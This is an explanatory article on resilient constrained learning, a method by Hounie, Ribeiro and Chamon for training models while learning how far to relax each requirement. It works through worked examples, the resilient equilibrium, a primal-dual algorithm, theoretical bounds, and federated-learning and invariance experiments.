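# Resilient constrained learning: how Luiz Chamon and colleagues let a learning system relax its requirements

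## Requirements as constraints, and why their levels are hard to set

Resilient constrained learning is a method for training machine-learning models to meet requirements when nobody knows beforehand what levels to set. The user specifies an ideal level for each requirement and a penalty for loosening it. Training then finds the model and how much to loosen each requirement at the same time. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) introduced the method in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

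Luiz Chamon is an assistant professor at École polytechnique in France who works on optimisation, control and machine learning. When the paper appeared, Ignacio Hounie and Alejandro Ribeiro were at the University of Pennsylvania, where Chamon had earned a doctorate. Ribeiro also worked with Chamon on the theory behind the paper.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters until its average error on a set of examples, the loss, is as low as possible. Anything the loss leaves out doesn't influence the result. Chamon (2024), in the slides *learning under requirements*, puts this as "Learning is doing exactly what we asked for". On this view, a fragile or biased model is often the result of correctly minimizing an incomplete loss. For example, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, trained a classifier to 93.5% accuracy on pictures of clothing,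 then altered the test pictures with small changes chosen to mislead it. The classifier, whose training loss had not covered altered pictures, got every one of them wrong.

Chamon's remedy is to state each requirement explicitly, as a constraint on training. SimTech (2022), a research centre in Stuttgart, announced a talk in which Chamon proposed moving from "objective-centric" to "constraint-driven" learning. *The 5 W's and H of constrained learning*, Chamon's keynote at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, argues that the change is urgent because machine learning now automates whole systems, so a model faces a growing set of requirements that may conflict. The aim is "engineered intelligence that explicitly does what we want". The slides first present constrained learning as the right way to learn under requirements, but the last page more modestly calls it "a good tool". Chamon and Ribeiro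 also warn that training a model under constraints does not by itself make it safe or fair, since much depends on which constraints people choose, and that choice can introduce bias.

### The constrained learning problem

Let fθ be a model with parameters θ, which turns an input x into a prediction, and let y be the correct answer. A loss ℓ₀ measures how bad the prediction is. Constrained learning adds further losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ, one for each requirement:

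minimise over θ: E₀[ℓ₀(fθ(x), y)]

subject to: Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(fθ(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ, for i = 1, …, m

Here Eᵢ is the average over a data distribution Dᵢ, which can differ between requirements. Dᵢ could consist of deliberately disturbed inputs for a robustness requirement, or data about people in one protected group for a fairness requirement. The number cᵢ is the level of the requirement. A requirement at the level first written down is called a *nominal requirement*. A set of requirements is *feasible* if at least one available model meets them all, and *infeasible* otherwise.

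Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the objective to minimize is (θ−3)², and the only requirement is θ ≤ 1. Without the requirement, training would settle at θ = 3, where the objective is 0. The requirement moves the best choice to θ = 1 and raises the objective to 4.

Most practitioners instead add each requirement to the training loss as a penalty with a fixed weight. In the example, they would minimise (θ−3)² + γ(θ−1), where γ is the weight, and get θ = 3 − γ/2. A weight of 4 gives θ = 1, the same as the constrained answer. A weight of 2 gives θ = 2, which breaks the requirement, while a weight of 6 gives θ = 0, which meets it by more than it needs to and raises the objective to 9.

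So the two formulations can give the same solution, but the weight of 4 is right only because the objective's target is 3. If new data moved that target to 5, the old weight would give θ = 3 and the user would need a weight of 8, while the constraint would still be θ ≤ 1. Chamon's main contrast between the approaches is that the right penalty weight depends on the dataset, the model and the performance measure, whereas the level of a constraint depends on the requirement.

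In convex optimisation, where the objective and the requirements are bowl-shaped and the set of available models has no gaps, every constrained problem has an equivalent penalised one. In other problems, the right penalty weight may not exist. For example, suppose model A has objective 0 and requirement loss 2, B has 3 and 1, and C has 4 and 0. If the limit on the requirement loss is 1, B is the best admissible model, but no penalty weight selects it. The penalised loss is lowest for A when the weight is below 2 and for C when it is above 2. At exactly 2, A and C tie ahead of B. Someone tuning the weight would see the result jump from A, which violates the requirement, to C, which is more cautious than necessary.

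Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so this could be a serious problem for them. But Hounie and colleagues point out that a similar equivalence holds when the models are expressive enough. Roughly, an expressive class also contains a model that behaves like A on a suitable half of the inputs and like C on the rest. This model has an objective of 2 and a requirement loss of 1, which beats B, and no model has a lower penalised loss at a weight of 2.

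Classical learning theory can guarantee that the penalised sum will be about as low on new data as it was in training. Chamon and Ribeiro stress that this guarantee does not cover the requirement inside the sum, because one term can rise while the other falls.

Their 2020 theory supplies the missing guarantee. Classically, a class of models is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if enough samples yield, with high probability, a model whose loss is close to the best possible. Chamon and Ribeiro added the condition that the model must also meet the requirements on new data, up to a small error. They proved, under technical assumptions, that this stricter kind of learning needs the same order of samples as ordinary learning, (d + log(1/δ))/ε² for an error ε, a failure probability δ and a model class of complexity d. In practice, they use a *primal-dual algorithm*, which alternates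 between improving the model for the current penalty weights and raising the weights of violated constraints. If the class of models is not rich enough, an additional error remains, and it is larger for stricter requirements. The paper also claimed that a learner can simply impose the requirements on sample averages and solve the resulting problem. This claim was too strong, and the 2023 paper contains a counterexample, described below.

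### What a requirement costs

Relaxing the requirements by u means replacing each level cᵢ with cᵢ + uᵢ, where no uᵢ is negative. The *perturbation function* P*(u) is the lowest objective value attainable after this relaxation. It never rises as u grows, because any model that met the tighter requirements also meets the looser ones.

In the one-parameter example the relaxed requirement is θ ≤ 1 + u. Up to u = 2 the best choice is θ = 1 + u, so

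P*(u) = (2−u)², for u between 0 and 2.

Beyond that the function stays at 0, because θ = 3 is then admissible. At u = 0 its slope is −4. The size of that slope is the requirement's *Lagrange multiplier*, λ = 4, which measures how fast the objective improves when the user loosens the requirement slightly. Loosening it by 0.1 lowers the objective from 4 to 3.61, a drop of 0.39, which is close to the estimate of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

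This λ = 4 is also the penalty weight that reproduced the constrained answer. In convex problems generally, the weight that makes the penalised problem match the constrained one is the rate at which the best achievable objective improves as the constraint loosens. The multiplier falls to 2 at u = 1 and is 0 from u = 2 onwards. A requirement with a multiplier above zero is *binding*, meaning that relaxing it would improve the objective.

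When there are many requirements and their losses share a scale, the multipliers show which are hardest to meet. Chamon and Ribeiro trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and required each person's prediction to stay nearly the same if the recorded gender changed. Changing the gender altered the prediction for about 8% of the test set without this requirement and for less than 1% with it. The fifth of the training examples with the largest multipliers had a markedly higher share of people who were non-white, married or born outside the United States. The gender requirement was hardest to meet for these people, which Chamon and Ribeiro attribute to other prejudices in the data that go along with sexism.

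### Why the right level is hard to choose

A constraint level has a plain meaning, unlike a penalty weight, but someone still has to choose it. This is hard partly because requirements can conflict. If the example has a second requirement, θ ≥ 2, no θ satisfies both. Loosening the first by 1 restores feasibility at θ = 2, with an objective of 1. Loosening the second by 1 restores it at θ = 1, with an objective of 4. The total loosening is the same, but the outcomes are far apart, and this can't be seen from either requirement alone.

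The effect of a requirement's level also depends on things the user does not know. Hounie and colleagues use the example of image classifiers that should give the same answer when a picture is rotated or shifted. Some invariance is clearly useful, but how much depends on how far the true data share it, how common it is in the dataset, and whether the model can represent it. A classifier of handwritten digits that ignored half-turns entirely could not tell a 6 from a 9. In the one-parameter example, the same requirement, θ ≤ 1, raises the lowest achievable loss by 4 when the target is 3 but by only 0.04 when the target is 1.2.

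For a real model, P*(u) has no formula. Computing each value takes a full training run, so the user learns how much performance a level sacrifices only after training the model. The loss is sometimes small. In one of Chamon's examples, a limit on racial disparity in predictions of reoffending reduced accuracy from 68% to 67%, which nobody could have predicted from the limit alone. Users usually search over candidate levels, but this soon requires a lot of computation. Ten candidates for each of five requirements make 100,000 combinations.

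Finally, a level that is right for the true distribution can be wrong for a sample of it. An appendix to the 2023 paper gives an example with two parameters, four candidate models and two true requirements, θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≤ 1. The learner has only sample averages, which turn these requirements into θ₁ ≥ 1 + eθ₂ and θ₂ ≤ 1 + eθ₁, where e is a sampling error that shrinks towards zero as data accumulate but is almost surely never exactly zero.

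| Candidate (θ₁, θ₂) | True objective | Meets the true requirements | Meets them in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (1/2, 1/2) | 1/32 | no | never |
| b (1, 1) | 1/16 | yes, exactly at both limits | only if e = 0 |
| c (1, 1/3) | 5/48 | yes | only if e ≤ 0 |
| d (1, 0) | 1/8 | yes | always |

The right answer is b, but one of the two sample requirements excludes it whether e is positive or negative. The learner then ends up with c, whose objective is two thirds higher than b's, or d, whose objective is twice b's. More data do not help, because an error of any size is enough to exclude b.

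Relaxing the requirements can fix this, within limits. Suppose e = 0.05, there is enough data for the sample objectives to be close to the true ones, and we relax both requirements by the same amount. If that amount is below 0.05, b is still excluded. If it is 0.525 or more, candidate a becomes admissible and is chosen for its better objective value, although it badly violates the true requirement on θ₁. Only relaxations between those values lead to b.

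Hounie and colleagues built the example to make the failure total. With a continuous range of models, some neighbour of b would usually be admissible and nearly as good. But the mechanism is ordinary. When a requirement is binding, the best model lies right at the requirement's limit, where a small measurement error determines whether the model counts as admissible.

### The proposal

Hounie and colleagues treat the nominal levels as a starting point and solve for the relaxation u during training. The user supplies a *relaxation cost* h(u), which grows as the requirements loosen. Training settles at the *resilient equilibrium*, where loosening the requirements slightly more would improve the objective by as much as it would raise the relaxation cost. Training therefore tends to loosen requirements more when they are harder to satisfy. In the four-candidate problem, with half the sum of the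 squared relaxations as the cost, the method selects b with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−0.08N) once the number of samples N is large. Chamon and co-authors had tried the same idea in control problems in 2020.

The 2023 paper takes the term "resilient" from ecology, citing C. S. Holling, who in 1973 distinguished an ecosystem's resilience, its capacity to absorb a disturbance and persist, from its stability, its tendency to return to a fixed state. Hounie and colleagues use the word for systems that adapt to disruption by changing how they operate. In their setting, the disruption is a requirement that proves too demanding for the data and the model, and the system adapts by relaxing that requirement.

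## How the method decides how far to relax each requirement

As a requirement loosens, each further step improves the objective by less, while its cost rises or stays the same. At the resilient equilibrium the two rates match. Hounie and colleagues define it as a relaxation u* that satisfies

∇h(u*) ∈ −∂P*(u*)

The left side is the gradient of the relaxation cost h, which gives the rate at which h rises as each requirement is loosened. On the right, ∂P*(u*) is the subdifferential of the perturbation function, the set of slopes of all straight lines (or planes, if there are several requirements) that touch the graph of P* at u* and never rise above it. Where P* is smooth, there is only one such slope, and the minus sign turns it into the marginal gain. The user may choose any h that is convex, differentiable, increasing and zero at u = 0.

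### One requirement, two kinds of cost

In the one-parameter example the objective is (θ−3)² and the requirement is θ ≤ 1, so P*(u) = (2−u)² and the marginal gain is 4 − 2u. Suppose the user picks the quadratic cost αu², whose marginal cost is 2αu. The two are equal at

u = 2/(1+α).

With a linear cost γu, the marginal cost is γ everywhere, and the equilibrium is u = 2 − γ/2 as long as γ is below 4. When γ is 4 or more, even a small relaxation adds at least as much cost as it takes off P*, so u = 0. The definition covers this case because relaxations cannot be negative. The graph of P* therefore starts at u = 0, and every line through that endpoint with slope −4 or less stays on or below the graph, so −∂P*(0) contains every number from 4 up.

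| Relaxation cost | Relaxation u | Model θ | Objective | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 9u² | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.24 | 3.6 |
| 2u | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6u | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

How far the method relaxes a requirement therefore depends on the shape of the cost as much as its size. A quadratic cost has zero slope at u = 0, so a very small relaxation adds almost nothing to it, and the method relaxes every binding requirement, including one that the model could have met. Raising α shrinks the relaxation but never removes it. A linear cost leaves a feasible set of requirements unrelaxed if its slope for each requirement is at least that requirement's nominal multiplier, but the user doesn't know those multipliers before training. When the set is infeasible, whether the method relaxes a given requirement under a linear cost depends on the objective and on the cost's slopes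 for the other requirements. If a requirement must hold under all circumstances, the user has to exclude it from relaxation.

### When an equilibrium exists

An equilibrium is a minimum of P*(u) + h(u), and Hounie and colleagues prove existence by showing that this sum has one. Because the losses are bounded, relaxing the requirements beyond some point no longer lowers P*(u), while the cost h(u) keeps rising. The minimum can therefore be sought within a bounded region, where a convex function of this kind attains it. If h is strictly convex, like the quadratic cost, the minimum is unique.

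With a linear cost, more than one relaxation can be an equilibrium. If the objective were |θ−3|, the marginal gain would be 1 from u = 0 to u = 2. With a marginal cost of γ = 1, every relaxation in that range would be an equilibrium.

The proof also needs P* to be convex, but P* may not be convex when the set of models is small. In the earlier example, model A has objective 0 and requirement loss 2, B has 3 and 1, and C has 4 and 0. If the nominal level is 0, P* is a step function that equals 4 until u reaches 1, 3 until u reaches 2, and 0 from there on. With the cost αu² and α above 1/2, no relaxation satisfies the definition.

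Using A on some inputs and C on others replaces the staircase with the straight line 4 − 2u, and the equilibrium is then u = 1/α. Hounie and colleagues combine functions in the same way to prove that P* is convex for an idealised, very rich class of functions. The result holds even when the losses are not convex, provided that no single input has positive probability. Their definition applies to this ideal class, which a neural network only approximates.

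### Two forms that a computer can use

Nobody can draw P* for a real model, so the definition does not directly give a way to compute u*. The first reformulation uses multipliers:

∇h(u*) = λ*(u*)

Here λ*(u*) are the Lagrange multipliers of the relaxed problem. Any u* that satisfies this equation is a resilient equilibrium, but an equilibrium is guaranteed to satisfy the equation only under extra conditions. In the last row of the table, u = 0 is the equilibrium but does not satisfy the equation, because the marginal cost is 6 and the multiplier is 4.

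The second form treats the relaxation as one more thing to optimise:

minimise over θ and u ≥ 0: E₀[ℓ₀(fθ(x), y)] + h(u)

subject to: Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(fθ(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ + uᵢ, for i = 1, …, m

Over the ideal class, the solutions of a single constrained problem are exactly the resilient equilibria with their models. Solving that problem therefore gives the user both the relaxation levels and the model, without training a separate model for each candidate level.

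### Which requirement gives way in a conflict

The joint form makes it easy to work through an example with conflicting requirements. Suppose the task is to minimise θ² subject to θ ≥ 2 and θ ≤ 1. After relaxation the requirements are θ ≥ 2 − u₁ and θ ≤ 1 + u₂, and both can hold only if u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1. Let the relaxation cost be α(u₁² + u₂²).

For α of 1 or more, the best θ lies between 1 and 2, and the smallest relaxations that allow it are u₁ = 2 − θ and u₂ = θ − 1. Substituting these and setting the derivative to zero gives θ = 3α/(1+2α).

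| α | θ | u₁ (for θ ≥ 2) | u₂ (for θ ≤ 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| very large | near 3/2 | near 1/2 | near 1/2 |

The objective pulls θ towards 0, so loosening θ ≥ 2 improves it and loosening θ ≤ 1 does not. At α = 1, the method relaxes only the first requirement. As α increases, relaxation is penalized more heavily relative to the objective, and the method approaches the relaxation that restores feasibility with the smallest sum of squares. Below α = 1, it relaxes the first requirement by more than is needed for feasibility. For example, u₁ is 4/3 at α = 1/2.

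The relaxations change if either the objective or the weights in the relaxation cost change. With the objective (θ−3)² and α = 4, they swap to 1/3 and 2/3. With the original objective and the cost 10u₁² + u₂², they are 0.25 and 0.75, whereas equal weights of 1 gave 1 and 0. With a linear cost γ(u₁ + u₂), every θ between 1 and 2 has the same cost, because each needs a total relaxation of exactly 1, so the objective alone determines which θ in that range is best. With the original objective and any γ of 2 or more, θ ≥ 2 is relaxed by 1 and θ ≤ 1 is not relaxed.

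Equal penalties for relaxing two requirements are therefore not neutral. By design, the method will usually relax a requirement further if it conflicts with the objective, but the user may care more about that requirement than the other.

### The algorithm

Hounie and colleagues solve the joint problem with a primal-dual algorithm that repeats three updates:

1. **Model.** With the multipliers fixed, take several gradient steps on the penalised loss ℓ₀ + λ₁ℓ₁ + … + λₘℓₘ. This is ordinary training with weighted penalties.
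2. **Relaxation.** Change each uᵢ by η_u(λᵢ − ∂h/∂uᵢ), where η_u is a step size, and replace a negative result with 0. A requirement loosens when its multiplier exceeds its marginal relaxation cost and tightens when it falls short.
3. **Multipliers.** Change each λᵢ by η_λ times the amount by which the average requirement loss exceeds cᵢ + uᵢ, and again replace a negative result with 0. The weight rises while the model violates the relaxed level and falls while the model has room to spare.

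Here is a run on the one-parameter example with the cost u², starting from u = 0 and λ = 0. Both step sizes are 0.5. For simplicity, each round solves the model step exactly, which gives θ = 3 − λ/2. The updates to u and λ use the previous round's u and λ.

| Round | θ | u | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 1.03 | 2.11 |
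| limit | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At first the model ignores the requirement. The violation raises the multiplier, which pushes θ down and u up until they meet.

For common costs, the relaxation needs no separate update. With the cost αu², the second update settles at u = λ/(2α), so the program can substitute that value. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) did this in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, where they trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so that each layer lowers the loss. They note that the quadratic cost acts like weight decay on the multipliers, because each update first shrinks a multiplier by a fixed fraction. This matters most when the requirements can't all be met, because without relaxation some requirement is violated in every round and the multipliers can grow without limit.

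A linear cost γu amounts to capping the multiplier at γ. If the multiplier exceeded γ, u would keep growing until the violation disappeared. *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks for Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (2015) had already derived this upper bound for its own slack variables. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), by Boero, Hounie, Chamon and colleagues, proved the correspondence for requirements that must hold at almost every data point. Its program clips any multiplier above γ. Linear costs favour relaxing the requirement at a few points and leaving it unchanged at the rest. A lower cap tightens the paper's bound on the error caused by finite samples, but it also penalizes relaxation less, so the learner may drift further from the original requirements.

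### Older methods as special cases

Paying for slack is much older than resilient learning. The soft-margin support vector machine, a classic method for separating two classes, minimises

½‖θ‖² + γ(u₁ + … + uₘ), subject to 1 − yᵢθᵀxᵢ ≤ uᵢ and uᵢ ≥ 0,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1. Each training example is a requirement: the classifier must place it on the correct side of the boundary with a margin to spare. The hard-margin version sets every uᵢ to 0 and has no solution when the classes overlap. The soft-margin version lets some examples fall short at a price of γ per unit, so Hounie and colleagues classify it as resilient learning with a linear cost.

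A fixed penalty with weight γ gives the same answer as a linear relaxation cost of γu, unless the penalised model meets the requirement with room to spare. In the example, a weight of 2 and a cost of 2u both lead to θ = 2. When both are raised to 6, the penalty pushes θ down to 0, well past the requirement, while the resilient solution stops at θ = 1 because lowering θ further would not reduce the relaxation cost.

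The 2023 paper extends this older idea by defining a requirement's difficulty in terms of the objective's sensitivity to it, and by providing a guarantee that covers neural networks.

### What the theory guarantees

The algorithm works with a finite sample and a limited model, whereas the equilibrium belongs to the true distribution and the ideal class. Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the difference this makes to the optimal value. It assumes that:

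- P* is convex;
- after some finite relaxation, at least one function in the ideal class meets every requirement with a margin;
- the losses are M-Lipschitz, meaning that changing a prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most M times as much;
- for every function in the ideal class, some available model is within an average distance ν of it;
- with probability 1 − δ, the average loss on N samples is within ξ of the true average for every available model at once.

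Let P_R be the lowest value of the objective plus the relaxation cost over the ideal class. Let D_R be the value of the dual problem on the sample, in which the multipliers are chosen to make the lowest attainable penalised loss, relaxation cost included, as high as possible. Then, with probability at least 1 − (3m+2)δ,

|P_R − D_R| ≤ [h(u* + Mν) − h(u*)] + Mν + (1+Δ)ξ,

where Mν is added to every component of u*, and Δ is the larger of the summed optimal multipliers with true and with sampled averages.

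The first two terms come from the model's limited expressiveness. Replacing an ideal function with the nearest available model can raise each loss by up to Mν. The bracket is the added penalty for loosening every requirement by a further Mν, and the separate Mν is the effect on the objective. The last term is sampling error, which grows with the multipliers because they magnify any error in measuring the requirements.

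In the example with cost u², u* = 1 and the multiplier is about 2. If Mν and ξ were both 0.01, the three terms would be roughly 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, compared with an optimal value of 2 (an objective of 1 plus a relaxation cost of 1). Relaxing would also shrink the sampling term from about 0.05 to 0.03, because the multiplier is 4 at the nominal level.

However, the theorem shows only that two numbers are close, not that the trained model meets the relaxed levels. In the example of models A, B and C, again with a nominal level of 0 and the cost u², the multiplier settles at 2 and the relaxation at 1, both correct for the richer class. But A and C have the same penalised loss at a weight of 2, so training may return A, whose requirement loss of 2 is twice the relaxed level.

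In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (ICLR 2024), Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro studied this gap for constrained learning without relaxation. In one experiment, they trained a network to predict reoffending under several fairness requirements. Even after its accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one requirement in 85% of the iterations, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would probably have produced a model that violated one. The standard remedy is to store the models from many iterations and pick one at random for each prediction, but this takes a lot of memory and makes individual decisions harder to explain.

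Elenter and colleagues proved that rich models reduce the problem. Under their assumptions, any model that minimises the penalised loss at the optimal multipliers has requirement losses close to those of the ideal solution, which meets every requirement. The bound on the difference shrinks with the square root of the approximation error ν, so cutting ν to a quarter roughly halves the bound. The bound is looser for stricter requirements, which have larger multipliers. In the experiment, increasing the network's capacity cut the violations by up to a factor of ten, and the final model did about as well as random selection.

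This result is useful in practice, but it needs stronger assumptions than Theorem 1. The objective must be strongly convex as a function of the predictions, and the requirements must not be redundant at the optimum, a condition the paper calls "not straightforward to satisfy at first sight". The analysis also leaves out the error from minimising the penalised loss on a finite sample. Users of the resilient method should still measure the trained model's requirement losses on fresh data and compare them with the relaxed levels.

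### Is a price any easier to choose than a level?

One objection is that the user still has to pick a number without knowing the right value, now α instead of the requirement's level. The choice matters, since raising α from 1 to 9 in the example cuts the relaxation from 1 to 0.2. The right α also depends on the objective's units. Adding a constant to the objective leaves the equilibrium unchanged, but if the user multiplies the objective by ten, they must also multiply α by ten to keep the same equilibrium.

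Hounie and colleagues reply that, unlike a fixed penalty, h does not weigh the requirements directly, because the equilibrium also depends on how hard each requirement is to satisfy. One coefficient, α, can set the overall trade-off while the data determine how far each requirement is relaxed. Trying ten values of α therefore takes only ten training runs, however many requirements there are. The paper also tests how much the results depend on the size and shape of h.

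The reply is convincing for a quadratic cost but much weaker for a linear one. Suppose new data move the objective's target from 3 to 5. With the cost 9u², the multiplier doubles from 3.6 to 7.2, and the relaxation rises only from 0.2 to 0.4. With the cost 4u, the multiplier stays at its cap of 4 and the relaxation jumps from 0 to 2, which is the same failure that made a fixed penalty weight unreliable.

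Later work by the same research group tunes the penalty for relaxing a requirement. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, call the penalty's coefficient a "tunable parameter" because the appropriate relaxation is generally not known in advance. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues searched for theirs separately for different models and found values between 0.71 and 0.78 for video denoising and 1.99 for one of the text classifiers.

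Using a single coefficient α for all requirements also makes sense only if their losses are on comparable scales and the user minds violating them equally. Otherwise the user needs several coefficients, and much of the advantage of having only one number to choose is lost. But α has a meaning that the user can reason about before training. Suppose the user decides that once a requirement has been loosened by 0.1, loosening it further is worthwhile only if the objective improves by at least 2 per unit of relaxation. The penalty αu² for a relaxation u grows at a rate of 2αu, so 2α × 0.1 = 2 and α = 10.

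## What the experiments in supervised learning found

Hounie and colleagues tested the 2023 method on two tasks. In the first, each requirement protects one participant in a shared training effort. In the second, the requirements are guesses about the data, some of them wrong. Loosening a requirement has very different consequences in the two tasks.

### One model for 100 clients

In federated learning, many clients, such as hospitals or phones, train one model together while each keeps its own data. Training usually minimises the average loss over the clients, which can produce a model that works poorly for some of them. Hounie and colleagues therefore required each client's loss to exceed the average by no more than 0.1. With 100 clients, this makes 100 requirements.

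The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. The researchers kept only 10% or 20% of the training pictures in three of each dataset's ten classes and gave every client a different mix of classes. It is hard to make the shared model perform well for clients with many pictures from these minority classes, because it is trained on few such pictures and the average loss depends mostly on the other classes.

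The algorithm trains the model on a weighted average of the clients' losses, in which client i has the weight 1 + λᵢ minus the average multiplier. If one client has a multiplier of 0.5 and the other 99 have 0, that client's weight is 1.495 and the others' are 0.995. The main experiments used the sum of the squared relaxations as the cost, so this client's relaxation would settle at half its multiplier, or 0.25. This would raise the amount by which its loss could exceed the average from 0.1 to 0.35. Each client can update its own relaxation privately, because the server needs only the averages of the losses and multipliers.

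As intended, the method relaxed the requirement more for clients with a larger share of minority-class pictures. Raising the coefficient α from 2 to 1,000 shrank the relaxations almost to nothing and raised the average training loss from a little over 0.05 to about 0.06.

Hounie and colleagues mainly compared their resilient method with a constrained method that Shen and colleagues published in 2022, which imposes the same requirements without learned relaxations. They ranked the clients by test accuracy under each method and compared clients of the same rank. In the table, gains, drops and ranges are in percentage points of accuracy. The range is the gap between the best and worst clients, and the arrows go from the constrained method's result to the resilient method's.

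| Dataset, share of minority pictures kept | Ranks that improved | Largest gain | Largest drop | Mean accuracy (%) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 77% | 1.5 | 10.0 | 81.5 → 81.5 | 35.8 → 46.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 79% | 2.1 | 9.1 | 82.4 → 82.6 | 32.0 → 41.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 92% | 4.8 | 23.3 | 92.6 → 93.4 | 28.6 → 50.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 94% | 2.6 | 19.4 | 93.8 → 94.4 | 28.6 → 45.8 |

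Most ranks gained a little accuracy and a few lost a lot. In the third row, a range of 50.6 points means that the worst client had an accuracy of at most 49.4%, since the best cannot exceed 100%. Under the constrained method, the worst client had an accuracy of at least 64.0%, since the best client is at least as accurate as the mean of 92.6%. The mean was only 0.8 points lower under the constrained method.

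The comparison by rank also does not show which clients lost accuracy. Suppose clients A, B and C have accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 under one method and 72, 91 and 81 under another. Accuracy rises at every rank, from 90 to 91, from 80 to 81 and from 70 to 72, yet client A has lost 18 points. The published figures therefore show that accuracy improved at 92% of positions in the ranking, but not that 92% of clients were better off.

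A third method, which Wang and colleagues designed in 2021 for imbalanced classes, had a wider range than the resilient method in all four settings, up to 64.1 points. So the resilient method still protected the worst clients to some extent. The resilient method also had higher mean accuracy in three settings, but in the fourth it reached 82.6%, against 83.4% for the third method.

Hounie and colleagues also report that fewer clients violated their requirements at the end of resilient training, and that some outlying clients had larger violations on test data under the constrained method. They attribute this partly to overly strict requirements generalising poorly. These results are hard to reconcile with the wider accuracy ranges. They do not specify whether they measured violations against the nominal or the relaxed levels, and a resilient model would have fewer violations of the relaxed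 levels almost by construction.

### When the hardest requirement protects the worst-off

Hounie and colleagues write that the method "should sacrifice the performance of outliers" to benefit the majority. But the purpose of requiring similar losses was to protect the outliers, and the requirement resembles a common fairness condition, equal error rates between groups. The method relaxes this requirement most where it is hardest to meet, so the protection it offers is weak.

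There is also a good argument for relaxing the requirement. One client with mislabelled or very unusual data can make it nearly impossible to meet, and training then makes the model worse for the other 99 clients while barely helping that one. Shen and colleagues had already addressed this by capping the multipliers, which amounts to using a linear relaxation cost.

A multiplier can be large because a requirement is unreasonable or because the objective gives little weight to the people it protects, and the multiplier alone can't distinguish the two cases. If 99 of 100 clients gain 1 point and the last loses 23, the average still improves by 0.76 points. In Chamon and Ribeiro's income experiment, non-white and foreign-born people more often had the largest multipliers, so a quadratic cost would probably have loosened the gender requirement most for them.

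The user can respond by raising the penalty for relaxing some clients' requirements, or by excluding those clients from relaxation altogether. Training returns a relaxation for each client, so anyone can check which clients were disadvantaged. But training does not show why a client's requirements are hard to meet, and the user has to judge that to choose which clients deserve more protection.

### Invariances that may be false

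The second task was image classification, with requirements that the classifier still work on rotated, shifted or rescaled pictures. If such a requirement does not suit the data, training can abandon it without harming anyone.

Hounie and colleagues made five versions each of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST. They left one version unchanged and randomly transformed every picture in the other four. They rotated the pictures by up to 180 degrees in one version and up to 90 degrees in another, shifted them by up to 8 pixels in a third, and scaled them by a factor between one half and two in the fourth. They then trained a classifier on each version with the same three requirements. Its loss had to be at most 0.1 on pictures rotated by up to 180 degrees, on pictures shifted by up to 16 pixels, and on pictures scaled by a factor between about 0.22 and 4.5.

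At most one of these requirements matched how the researchers had transformed the data, and even that one was usually too broad. The pictures are only 28 pixels wide, so a shift of 16 pixels can push much of a digit out of the frame. As hoped, the relaxations were considerably smaller for the kind of transformation that the researchers had built into a dataset than for the others.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Augerino, a method from 2020, learns from the training data which transformations a classifier should ignore.

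| Data | No requirements | Fixed requirements | Resilient | Augerino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotated up to 180° | 94.49 | 94.55 | 95.38 | **97.78** |
| MNIST, rotated up to 90° | 96.25 | 96.90 | **97.19** | 96.38 |
| MNIST, shifted | 94.64 | 93.74 | **95.21** | 94.65 |
| MNIST, scaled | 97.47 | 97.92 | **98.20** | 97.53 |
| MNIST, original | 98.45 | 98.74 | **98.86** | 98.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rotated up to 180° | 77.94 | 84.96 | **85.57** | 85.28 |
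| Fashion-MNIST, rotated up to 90° | 81.57 | 85.66 | **86.48** | 81.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, shifted | 79.23 | 83.61 | **85.06** | 81.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaled | 82.99 | 86.49 | **87.26** | 83.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, original | 90.20 | 91.02 | **91.55** | 90.09 |

The resilient method beat fixed requirements on all ten datasets, by 0.1 to 1.5 points. On shifted MNIST, training with fixed requirements scored 0.9 points below ordinary training, while relaxing them brought the score to 0.6 points above it. On Fashion-MNIST, most of the improvement over ordinary training came from adding the requirements, not from relaxing them. With full rotation, for example, fixed requirements added 7.0 points and relaxing them added another 0.6.

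Augerino made less than half as many errors as the resilient method on fully rotated MNIST. Full rotation is the one case where a requirement has exactly the right range, so there is less to gain from correcting it. On the fully rotated clothing pictures, the difference between the two methods was within the margins of error. These are small, easy datasets with invariances built in by the researchers, so the results are better evidence that the mechanism works than of what the method would add to a modern image classifier.

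### Changing the shape of the cost

Hounie and colleagues also tested how much the shape of the relaxation cost matters. They replaced the sum of squared relaxations in turn with the sum of the relaxations, the sum of their fourth powers, and the largest relaxation. The table shows the results for the 100 clients on Fashion-MNIST with 10% of the minority pictures. The third column gives the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles of client accuracy.

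| Relaxation cost | Mean accuracy (%) | Spread of the middle half | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power 1 (linear) | 93.3 | 2.5 | 49.5 |
| Power 2 (quadratic) | 93.4 | 2.4 | 50.6 |
| Power 4 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 45.6 |
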